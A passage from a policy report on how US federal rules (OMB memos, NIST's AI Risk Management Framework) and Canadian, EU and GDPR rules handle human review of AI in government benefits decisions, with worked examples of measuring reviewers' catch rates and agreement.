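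Finally, agencies must let end users and the public give feedback where appropriate. End users can include caseworkers, who may be the first to notice that a tool keeps misreading one kind of payslip. Their comments can help testers decide what to check, but agencies cannot calculate an error rate from them, because most people who miss an error will not report it.

### What "suitable" leaves open

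An agency could complete all seven practices without learning whether its reviewers correct any errors. Vought does not define suitable oversight or give agencies a way to determine it. He sets no review level, review threshold or minimum catch rate. He tells agencies to match their precautions to the expected risk and to plan how to switch off AI that is not "performing at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what level is appropriate.

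An agency could still gather a full set of calibration evidence under these rules by including caseworkers in its launch tests, assessing them on cases with known answers and sampling their decisions afterwards. Each step would count towards a practice that OMB already requires. But the agency could also comply by presenting only a workflow chart and a training record, so the public can learn very little about the quality of review from compliance alone.

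OMB may have had good reason not to be specific. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a history of the rules by a computer scientist and a law professor, Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out that agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. OMB's one technical office could not supervise them all and lacks expertise in most of the subjects. Friedler and Selbst conclude that OMB's rules therefore have to focus more on procedures it can check than on results.

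That is a convincing argument against a single catch rate for the whole government, because a reviewer who misses one error in five may be good enough when the AI's output concerns bullfrogs but not when it concerns suicide risk. It is a weaker argument against making each agency choose its own measure, explain its target and publish the result, because OMB could check that an agency had done so without expertise in the agency's subject.

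### What changed from the 2024 memo

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a Biden administration memo titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). The earlier memo, issued by Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, set separate requirements for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. According to Friedler and Selbst, much of it came from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 White House paper on protecting the public from automated systems. Friedler is not a detached observer, because she helped write the *Blueprint* and contributed to the 2024 memo.

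In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revise the memo. Friedler and Selbst expected large changes but were struck by how much remained, including the rule that agencies must stop using AI that does not meet the minimum practices. The clauses that affect human oversight changed more than the overall structure did.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses that agencies must presume are covered | AI that controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI that is a principal basis for the decision |
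| Exempting a listed use | The chief AI officer decides after a documented risk assessment and reports to OMB within 30 days | An appropriate official decides and notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Testing before launch | In conditions as close as possible to real use, taking account of feedback from operators and reviewers | In a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes |
| Independent check | An office outside the development team examines the impact assessment and test results, and checks that benefits outweigh risks | A reviewer outside the development team notes concerns about the impact assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk |
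| Human review of the whole use | At least yearly and after significant changes, with new real-world tests | Periodically, where feasible |
| Operators | Training, assessment and oversight, including against automation bias | Training, assessment and oversight |
| Decisions that need a person | The agency identifies decisions that AI may not make without additional oversight | The agency ensures "suitable" oversight |
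| Fail-safe | Required when immediate human intervention is not practicable | Required when practicable and consistent with existing practice |
| Appeal | Human consideration where practicable, or another form of oversight if the agency can't offer an appeal | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Telling people about an adverse AI decision | Required, with exceptions | Removed |
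| Choosing a human instead of AI | Required where practicable, except in areas such as fraud detection | Removed |

Vought's version drops half a sentence from the clause on operators, which may be the most important loss for evidence about reviewers. Young required agencies to make sure that "the human-based components of the system effectively manage risks". An agency would have needed some measure of its reviewers' performance to show that they were effective. Vought's clause requires training and assessment so that operators can manage risks, but omits the word "effectively".

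The same edit removed the reference to automation bias, which Young had defined in her glossary. Friedler and Selbst found that the new memo no longer contains the words "equity" or "bias", a change they connect with the administration's hostility to anti-discrimination policy. Automation bias is a different problem, but it may have been removed because its name includes the word "bias", rather than because of a judgement about caseworkers. Friedler and Selbst also warn that it is hard to tell policy changes from editing in a memo that is about a third shorter than the old one.

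The change to the oversight clause tightens the rules in one respect and loosens them in another. Young told agencies to identify any decisions that AI could not make without more oversight, but gave them no test for identifying them, so an agency could have concluded that it had no such decisions. Vought requires suitable oversight for every high-impact use. However, the old clause would have produced a list of decisions that outsiders could challenge, which the new clause need not do.

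The rule about presumed uses is narrower in the 2025 memo than in the 2024 memo, although Friedler and Selbst consider the range of covered AI largely unchanged and both memos use the "principal basis" test in their definitions. For example, a fraud score might strongly influence which claims investigators open, while the investigators' own inquiries decide the outcome. Under the 2024 memo, the agency had to presume that the score was covered until its chief AI officer had made a formal risk assessment. Under the 2025 wording, the agency can argue that the presumption never applied.

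Removing the duty to notify people also weakens the evidence from appeals, because someone who doesn't know that AI contributed to a refusal is less likely to question the AI's part in it. Without the yearly test, an agency can more easily keep relying on old results after its caseload has changed.

Even the 2024 memo set no numerical standard for review and did not explicitly require agencies to test people and software together. Young did want test conditions to resemble real use as closely as possible. That came closer to asking for a joint test, because in real use a caseworker often reviews the software's output before it affects the claimant.

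### Pilots and waivers

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. People must be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. Vought does not say how small or short a pilot has to be. The exemption is new, as Young encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing but excused AI from the practices only in narrower situations, such as controlled tests.

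A pilot is a good opportunity to measure reviewers, because the agency can make reference decisions for a few hundred real cases before committing to a full launch. But the agency does not have to collect this evidence while it has the exemption, and it could launch fully without doing so, as happened with Robodebt.

Agencies can also waive the practices, including the one on oversight. The chief AI officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of the particular system, that meeting a requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver and the evidence for it to OMB within 30 days, certify each year that it is still valid, and normally publish a summary.

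An agency that finds human review too slow might use the second ground. If it had measured its reviewers and found that they corrected almost nothing, it could also try the first ground, arguing that a backlog of unreviewed claims harmed people more than the software's errors did. The waiver rules are one of the few places in the memo where an agency has to produce evidence about a safeguard, but they apply only to agencies that want to omit a practice, not to those that claim to follow it.

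Few agencies seem to have needed waivers. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined 20 agency plans for following the memo. All but three described a waiver process, but no agency said it had approved a waiver. This could mean that agencies can easily meet the requirements, or that they find it simpler to classify a system as not high-impact.

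### What an agency needs from its vendor

Many agencies buy their AI, and they can't measure it if the vendor keeps the necessary data. In the procurement memo, Vought requires agencies to have contracting processes that preserve their access to the components they need to operate and monitor a system, for as long as necessary. He also encourages them to obtain documentation that lets them track the system's performance. Before buying, agencies should test products in conditions close to real use, where practicable, and decide as far as they can whether a likely use is high-impact. The rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts from the same date. Friedler and Selbst quote another clause, which requires contracts to ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses.

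To study human review, an agency would need the system's output and confidence score for each case, in a form it can match with the caseworker's decision. It would also need to know when the vendor changes the model. Vought does not list these items, but an agency could reasonably argue that it cannot monitor the system without them. The agency would be wise to put them in the contract, since a vendor may regard confidence scores as internal data.

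The agency should keep its test cases away from the vendor. M-25-21 encourages agencies to check that vendors have not used known test data to train their systems. A system trained on the test cases will look more accurate than it is, and the agency might then set its review threshold too low and let errors through unreviewed.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to document that they had put the minimum practices in place. They had to safely stop any high-impact use that did not comply by 3 April 2026. In the weeks after the deadline, FedScoop, a news outlet that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its report, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, also draws on agencies' public inventories of their AI uses.

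The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to report, filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses. These include tools that help staff review colonoscopy and breast exam results. The department moved four other uses back to an earlier stage or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. Its inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

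Other agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI systems. The Department of Energy had listed two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact, but reclassified both in April. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also reclassified a records management system, and had not yet met all the requirements for its one remaining deployed high-impact use. These decisions may well be right. A general office assistant is not normally a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and FedScoop reported in 2025 that Energy had set up a working group with a checklist for such questions. But reclassification removes the duty to produce evidence, so the reasons for it deserve as much scrutiny as a test result.

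Several inventories had gaps in the areas closest to human review. NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring procedures and independent review as incomplete. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Energy Department had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not classify the tool as high-impact.

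The departments of Homeland Security (DHS), Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not published updated inventories when FedScoop reported. DHS had been working at reduced capacity for more than 50 days because of a partial government shutdown. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse, since officials had known the deadline for a year. The delay mattered because DHS uses some of the government's most disputed AI, including Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by matching biometric data.

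None of the inventory entries that FedScoop describes includes a catch rate or any other measure of how well reviewers perform. The entries record whether an agency has completed a practice, so a full set of fields at Veterans Affairs is evidence of good record-keeping, but it does not show how often a doctor notices that the software has missed a tumour. Records at the Internal Revenue Service were less complete. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that an inspector general later found no documented impact assessment for two of the five high-impact uses he examined there.

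Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that agencies had effectively had two years to prepare, because many of the practices date from the 2024 memo. He was concerned that some still struggled to report progress. Preparation time matters even more for evidence about reviewers, because collecting it takes longer than filling in a form.

### Newer rules

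After M-25-21, OMB issued M-26-04 in December 2025, which governs how agencies buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It requires these models to be truthful and politically neutral, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Sellers may have to disclose how they have altered another company's model, for example with filters or hidden instructions. These disclosures could help an agency find out why a tool's behavior has changed, but the requirements that source describes apply to the model, not to the staff who check its work.

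On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. The new term covers the same systems for now, and agencies do not have to reissue older documents, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). Anyone looking for an agency's rules on human oversight may therefore have to search for both terms.

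DHS has tied its own oversight rules to OMB's definition of high-impact AI. Its January 2025 directive required human oversight whenever staff used AI for significant or final decisions, as well as for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised version requires oversight only for high-impact uses. If DHS officials decide that an AI output is not a principal basis for a decision, the directive no longer requires human oversight of that output.

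The department still bans denying government benefits solely on the basis of AI output. Its chief AI officer can now grant waivers even for prohibited uses, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Even without a waiver, an official who signed every refusal without reading it could still claim that the AI was not the sole basis for it. Green found the same weakness in bans on "solely" automated decisions.

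## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework say about human oversight?

OMB requires "suitable" human oversight of high-impact AI but gives agencies no way to find out whether theirs is suitable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, advises organisations to test their oversight procedures as well as their AI. This advice appears in guidance that accompanies its AI Risk Management Framework. It is voluntary, and NIST does not say what test result would be good enough.

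### A voluntary framework with four functions

NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. Congress had directed the work in a 2020 law on AI research and policy. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and suitable for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors, so a benefits office would use the same text as a bank or a hospital. Federal agencies must follow OMB's rules whether or not they use the framework.

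The part that organisations apply is in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which groups the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies, assign responsibilities and decide how much risk to accept.
- Map: establish what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm.
- Measure: test the system before launch and regularly afterwards.
- Manage: act on the results.

Under each function, NIST lists numbered outcomes that an organisation should achieve, such as MAP 3.5 on human oversight. It warns that the list is not a checklist and lets organisations choose among the outcomes. An agency can therefore say it uses the framework without applying any of the items on oversight.

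### Roles and proficiency

In GOVERN 3.2, NIST asks organisations to have policies that define and distinguish people's roles in "human-AI configurations" and in the oversight of AI systems. A configuration is a way of dividing work between people and software. The *Map* chapter of the Playbook, the framework's online companion of suggested actions, gives three examples: a system may decide by itself, defer to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion.

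Like the loop phrases, these configurations leave the amount of review open, so an agency's policy on roles should also name the review level.

NIST also recommends distinguishing the people who oversee a system from those who use it. A caseworker who depends on a tool to finish the day's files sees only a small share of its output and has little time to notice that its performance is getting worse. A supervisor who compares results across caseworkers is more likely to notice the decline.

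Under MAP 3.4, organisations should define, assess and document how operators, the people who work with the system's output, become proficient with the system's performance and trustworthiness. In the Playbook, NIST suggests setting proficiency standards, certifying operators for a particular use, involving them in tests under realistic conditions and tracking their outcomes afterwards. Tracking outcomes matters most for calibration evidence, because a certificate shows only that a caseworker could do the job when it was issued.

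NIST does not expect these operators to become computer scientists. Doctors who use AI bring their knowledge of medicine, and NIST sees the difficulty as using that knowledge without replacing it. By the same reasoning, a caseworker would gain more from practice on the kinds of claim the agency's tool gets wrong than from a lecture on machine learning.

The Playbook also warns of "selective adherence", or following a system's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. A caseworker who suspects self-employed people of hiding income might accept the software's mistaken accusations against them while questioning its accusations against others. The agency's overall catch rate could look acceptable even if reviewers were missing most of the errors affecting one group. The agency would have to calculate the catch rate separately for each group to detect this.

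### Testing the review procedure

In MAP 3.5, NIST asks organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, in line with their own policies. "Assess" could mean anything from a meeting to a controlled experiment, but the Playbook is more specific. It advises organisations to "evaluate AI system oversight practices for validity and reliability", and to retest them after any extensive change. When the stakes are high, NIST considers it vital to evaluate the risks and effectiveness of oversight procedures before deploying the system.

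This is close to Green's demand for proof before adoption, and NIST lists his paper among its references for MAP 3.5. The main difference is that under MAP 3.5 an organisation can keep the results internal and does not need the public approval that Green wanted.

Testing before launch makes sense because the agency can still change the procedure easily. If a trial shows that reviewers miss most errors, managers can give them more information, choose a different review level or drop the system. A year after launch, the agency may have cut its staff on the assumption that the procedure works.

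The Playbook's entry on MAP 3.5 does not define "valid" or "reliable". NIST uses the same two words in MEASURE 2.5, but applies them to the AI system itself. The usual meanings from measurement are a reasonable guide for a review procedure. A procedure is valid if it does what the agency relies on it to do. It is reliable if a case would get the same result from a different reviewer, or from the same reviewer on another day.

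### An example of validity

Suppose a housing office uses software to read applicants' documents and recommend whether they qualify for help with rent. The office relies on clerks to catch wrongful refusals. The software sometimes miscalculates income and sometimes overlooks a document, such as a medical letter. Clerks see the software's calculation and its summary of the file, but not the original documents.

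The office tests the clerks on 60 wrongful refusals, 50 caused by miscalculated income and 10 by overlooked documents. The clerks correct 45 of the first kind but only one of the second. Overall they catch 46 of the 60, or 77%, and the office reports that review works.

In real cases, however, the proportions are reversed, with 10 miscalculations for every 50 overlooked documents. At the same rates, the clerks would correct nine of the miscalculations and five of the overlooked documents, or 14 of the 60 errors (23%). The office claimed that the procedure checks for wrongful refusals. It does this poorly, although it is a valid check on arithmetic.

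The office made two mistakes. It designed a procedure that hid the evidence that clerks needed, and it tested that procedure on an unrepresentative set of errors. NIST's advice to test under conditions similar to deployment addresses the second mistake, provided the office matches the mix of cases as well as the screens and time limits.

### An example of reliability

Suppose two clerks separately check the same 200 recommendations. Each overturns 10, with only one in common. They disagree about 18 and agree about the other 182, so their rate of agreement is 91%.

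Two clerks who each picked 10 recommendations at random would agree almost as often, about 90.5% of the time, because both would leave most recommendations alone. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.05 here, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Whether the office overturns an applicant's refusal therefore depends almost entirely on which clerk gets the file.

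Agreement between clerks is not enough to make a review procedure good, because clerks who approve every recommendation agree perfectly and catch no errors. An agency may still be tempted to report agreement as a measure of quality, because calculating it takes only two clerks and a set of files. Testing validity also requires reference decisions, which cost more.

A good average can also hide poor reliability. If one regional office catches 90% of wrong outputs and another catches 30%, and both receive the same number of them, the agency's overall catch rate is 60%. Applicants in the second region still have much less protection than those in the first.

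### What the MEASURE items add

Most of the items under MEASURE are about the AI system, but an agency can apply several of them to its reviewers.

| Item | What NIST wants organisations to do | How an agency could apply it to review |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 1.1 | Document the risks they will not or cannot measure | State openly that it has not measured its catch rate |
| MEASURE 1.2 | Regularly assess whether existing controls are effective | Repeat its reviewer tests after launch |
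| MEASURE 1.3 | Involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers | Have another team choose the test cases and score the results |
| MEASURE 2.2 | Use representative people in evaluations with human subjects | Test ordinary caseworkers, not volunteers from head office |
| MEASURE 2.3 | Demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment | Give reviewers their normal workload and information |
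| MEASURE 2.4 | Monitor the system in use | Sample final decisions as well as the system's outputs |
| MEASURE 2.5 | Show that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results generalise | Say which kinds of case and which offices the test covered |

MEASURE 1.2 gives the strongest support for continued testing of reviewers. If an agency lists human review as a control on the risk of wrongful refusals, it should regularly check whether the review works. Under the MEASURE function, NIST also includes metrics for human-AI configurations and calls for test results to be reported with their uncertainty. For example, a catch rate of 80% based on 10 wrong outputs is much weaker evidence than the same rate based on 500.

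An agency could still satisfy MEASURE 2.3, 2.4 and 2.5 as written by testing and monitoring only the software. None of the items in the table specifically mentions error rates at each level of stated confidence. The closest is MAP 2.2, in which NIST asks organisations to document a system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output. An agency could satisfy that item with a written warning that the tool often misreads handwritten payslips, without knowing how often it does so when it reports 90% confidence.

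### Human-AI interaction and generative AI

Appendix C of the framework, listed in NIST's *Appendices*, covers human-AI interaction. The Playbook also covers this subject under MAP 3.4, where NIST acknowledges that questions remain about how to combine people and automation to manage risk.

In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, a supplement on systems that produce new content such as text or images. NIST says the profile is meant to help organisations identify the risks unique to these systems and to propose actions for managing them. Its subjects include human-AI configuration.

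Generative AI makes human review harder to test because a single answer can be partly right. A benefits chatbot might give the correct income limit but the wrong appeal deadline. Before testers can calculate the share of wrong answers that reviewers catch, they have to decide whether that answer counts as wrong, and whether a reviewer who changes only the wording has corrected it.

In the Playbook, NIST suggests reducing this difficulty by narrowing what the system does. It contrasts open-ended chatbots, whose risks are hard to map and measure, with a chatbot that leads people through fixed steps and answers from templates. An agency with 40 approved templates, for example, can record whether the chatbot chose the right one and, if not, whether the reviewer noticed.

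### No metric, error rate or penalty

MAP 3.5 makes the organisation's own policies the standard for human oversight. NIST does not say which metric an agency should use to assess its reviewers, what error rate is acceptable or what happens if the agency never tests them. Where no outside guideline exists, the Playbook says organisations should define their own reasonable risk tolerance, set a maximum risk level above which they will not deploy a system, and match their oversight resources to the level of risk.

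That advice affects practice only if the agency states its tolerance precisely. An agency that tolerates errors in no more than 1% of its final refusals has to measure how many are wrong after review. But NIST also lets organisations assess a system's impact on qualitative scales such as red, amber and green. An agency could rate its system amber, assign it "moderate" oversight and never produce a result that showed the oversight had failed.

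Supporters of this flexibility point to the range of organisations that use the framework. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, to preserve the framework's core structure. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), they argued that the framework gives everyone a common language, and that a voluntary approach that does not prescribe methods can work across jurisdictions. Companies have also invested heavily in applying the framework.

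There is also a scientific argument for flexibility. NIST expects that organisations may need to develop new kinds of measurement, and fixing a metric too early could do harm. If NIST had told agencies in 2023 to aim for a 10% override rate, reviewers could have met the target by changing correct outputs. A general framework also lets other authorities add detail, as Oregon has done with a form that maps to NIST's items.

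The trade associations' argument is less convincing for public agencies than for companies. A customer who distrusts a bank's software can often change banks, but a person who needs housing support usually cannot choose another agency. The agency that sets the risk tolerance also saves money when it reviews less, while its mistakes mostly harm applicants. NIST says that decisions on whether to deploy a system should be independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests, but because the framework is voluntary, nobody outside the agency has to check that they are.

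Flexibility also makes agencies hard to compare. Two agencies could report completing MAP 3.5, one after a trial with 2,000 cases and the other after a discussion among managers. Readers of such a report should ask what the agency did to assess its reviewers and what it found.

NIST calls evaluation before deployment vital when the stakes are high, so a benefits agency should not skip the test just because AI uses vary. OMB or a legislature could make this advice binding for benefits decisions without requiring the same catch rate everywhere.

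### The revision

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. In August 2026 NIST said the revision was still in progress. No revised text seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026, so the items on oversight apparently have not changed since 2023. NIST still lists the framework under its original name on its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which it updated the day after President Trump's order on terminology.

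The order does not mention human oversight, but it could affect GOVERN 3.2, the item on oversight roles, because that item falls under a heading about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST will have to change the heading to carry out the order, and it could then keep the item in place, move it or drop it. The order gives no reason to change MAP 3.4, MAP 3.5 or MEASURE 1.2, which don't refer to any of the subjects the White House wants removed. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after revising the framework, so the advice on validity and reliability will remain open to change for longer.

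NIST is also preparing guidance on how organisations should respond when AI systems fail or are attacked. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a workshop for that project warned that failures of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, may unfold faster than people can react. A catch rate from a test that gave clerks ten minutes per file would provide little evidence of whether a supervisor could stop such an agent in time.

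Until the new version appears, an agency that cites the framework in its records should name the version (AI RMF 1.0) and quote the items it relied on, because their numbering and wording may change.

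## How do other governments decide how much human review is needed?

NIST lets each organisation decide how much oversight an AI system needs. Canada calculates an impact level from a questionnaire, and that level determines whether a person must make the final decision. The European Union lists high-risk uses of AI and requires human oversight of all of them. The test in British law is whether a person's involvement in a decision is "meaningful". Australia's recent rules concern what agencies disclose. These approaches can be compared by what sets the level of review and what evidence an agency must have to support it.

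### Canada's impact score

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and applies to about 97 federal institutions. It covers more than OMB's single high-impact category. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists software that recommends to an officer whether to approve or deny a benefit as an example of a covered system, so a department can't avoid the directive by arguing that the officer makes the decision. The directive also covers pilots whose outputs affect real clients, and rule-based software that replaces human judgement. It excludes software that only automates calculations or applies clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age. The directive doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which Button, a Canadian digital services company, describes as one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making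 software.

A department that plans to use a covered system fills in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If the department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level.

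The human role at each level comes from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Impact level | Score | Human role in each decision | Outside experts to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None required | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | None required | At least one |
| III: high | 51–75% | Staff have set points at which to intervene, and a person makes the final decision | At least one |
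| IV: very high | 76–100% | Same as Level III | At least two |

The government amended the directive in June 2025. Button's guide to the amended version still describes direct human intervention as mandatory only at Level III and above. According to Etemad (2026) in *SCITUS*, a consultant's guide to Canadian AI rules, departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into compliance.

### A fictional grant system

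Suppose a Canadian department builds software that reads applications for a home-heating grant and recommends that an officer approve or refuse them. The department and its scores are invented, but the maximum scores are real.

| Section of the questionnaire | Maximum | The department's score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 28 |
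| Data | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 169 | 91 |

The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, as the rules require. The system scores 91 points, or 54% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, so an officer must make the final decision on every application. Its mitigation score is 50 out of 77, below the 62 needed for the deduction.

Before launch, the department has to complete the questionnaire again. By then it has consulted more groups, improved its audit trail and strengthened its privacy measures. These changes raise its mitigation score to 62, so it can now deduct 15% from its 91 points. That leaves 77.35, or 46% of the maximum. The system drops to Level II, so the department may let the software approve and refuse grants by itself.

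The improvements may well have made the system safer, but the department could earn those points without comparing the software's recommendations with reference decisions or finding out what the officers were contributing before it removed them. With one mitigation point fewer, it would have had to keep the officers. The deduction can move any system with a risk score between 51% and about 59% from Level III to Level II.

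A department can also get a lower score because its staff lack information, since the Treasury Board Secretariat tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. If such answers had taken seven points off the heating grant's score of 84, the score would have been just under 50%, and the system would have started at Level II. An unknown risk is usually a reason for more checking, but this rule can lead to less.

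The score measures more than what applicants could lose. Impact contributes at most 52 points, fewer than data. A system with the maximum points for impact and for the decision, and none elsewhere, would score 36% and could operate without human review. A real system is unlikely to have such an extreme profile, but the example shows why a department should read the impact answers as well as the final level.

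### What Canada's peer reviewers check

For systems at impact Level II or above, a department must have outside experts review the system and must publish their review, or a plain-language summary, before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to start by checking the questionnaire answers and confirming the impact level. If the answers don't match the evidence, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancy.

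Peer review is a useful check on a score that departments give themselves, but Level I systems don't need it. A department that underestimates a system's impact enough to rate it Level I therefore also avoids the experts who might have noticed the mistake. Outsiders can still read the published questionnaire and object.

The guide asks departments to give reviewers information on the model's performance, staff training and the points at which people can intervene. Reviewers assess these documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". A reviewer could therefore confirm that officers can overrule the software and still not know whether they do so in the right cases.

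A consultation draft from November 2024 came closer to addressing reviewers. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document human overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and use them to find and correct problems. At Levels III and IV, people would review the system's outputs "for accuracy and appropriateness". The government adopted amendments in June 2025. Its official summary of them, in *Progress on AI in government*, mentions better testing and monitoring but not overrides.

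Even under the proposed duty, departments would have known only how often officers overrode the system, unless they also established which overrides were right. But an override log is a good starting point, because testers can sample both the overrides and the outputs that officers left unchanged, then obtain reference decisions for both samples.

### The EU's high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in its Annex III instead of using a score. The list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Some tools that only do preparatory or narrow procedural work can be exempt from the high-risk category, unless they profile people.

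Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to put in place, according to the extract reproduced by the Council of Europe.

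Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when AI gives information or recommendations to a human decision-maker. OMB dropped its reference to automation bias in 2025.

Awareness is a weak standard, though, because a provider could display a warning about over-reliance above every recommendation and caseworkers might still accept wrong outputs just as often. A stronger duty would require the agency to test whether its caseworkers resist the bias.

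Article 14 of the EU AI Act specifies an amount of human review only for remote biometric identification systems. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if it would be disproportionate.

A second person helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. But two people who compare the same blurred photographs may be fooled by the same resemblance, and the figure could then be close to 20%. The Act does not require the agency to find out whether its own staff tend to make the same mistakes.

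Article 26 places duties on deployers, so it applies directly to a benefits agency. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions.

Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the effect of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights before they first use them. The assessment describes how and how often the agency will use the system, who may be affected, the likely harms, the oversight measures, and what the agency will do if the harms occur. The agency then reports the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

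This assessment would be well suited to presenting calibration evidence, but the Act requires only a description of how the agency implements human oversight. An agency could write that two trained caseworkers check every refusal without reporting how many wrongful refusals they miss. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, similarly finds that EU law more generally does too little about the quality of oversight and the place of overseers in governance.

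Agencies will not have to comply with these articles until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed these high-risk duties. The European Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position*.

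The European Disability Forum, an advocacy group, objects that the Omnibus weakens protections for fundamental rights, partly because developers and users of AI may now process sensitive data without consent to detect and correct bias. That worry is understandable, but an agency may need some of the same data to find out whether its system makes more mistakes about disabled claimants than about others. If the law permits it, the agency could also use the data to check whether reviewers miss more of the mistakes about disabled claimants.

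### When a score is itself the decision

Until the high-risk duties apply, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule on how far an agency can leave a decision to software. It restricts solely automated decisions unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

Human review has two separate functions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Dutch data protection authority explains in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that the article does not apply if a human meaningfully intervenes before the decision is made. When an automated decision is lawful because of a contract or consent, human intervention is one of the safeguards the person affected can demand. Benefits agencies are more likely to rely on a law that authorises automation, and in those cases Article 22 leaves the choice of safeguards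 to the legislature.

An agency can therefore choose between meaningful review of every decision and an automated process with a legal basis and safeguards. The GDPR does not specify how many errors reviewers must catch for their involvement to be meaningful. Under the final guidance that the Dutch authority published in July 2025, assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. By that standard, a clerk who sees only the software's summary of a claim would probably not be meaningfully involved.

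The EU's Court of Justice considered how heavily a decision can rely on a score in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, decided December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a negative score for a loan applicant, and the lender then refused the loan. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would not disclose its full method, and argued that it only supplied information while the lender made the decision.

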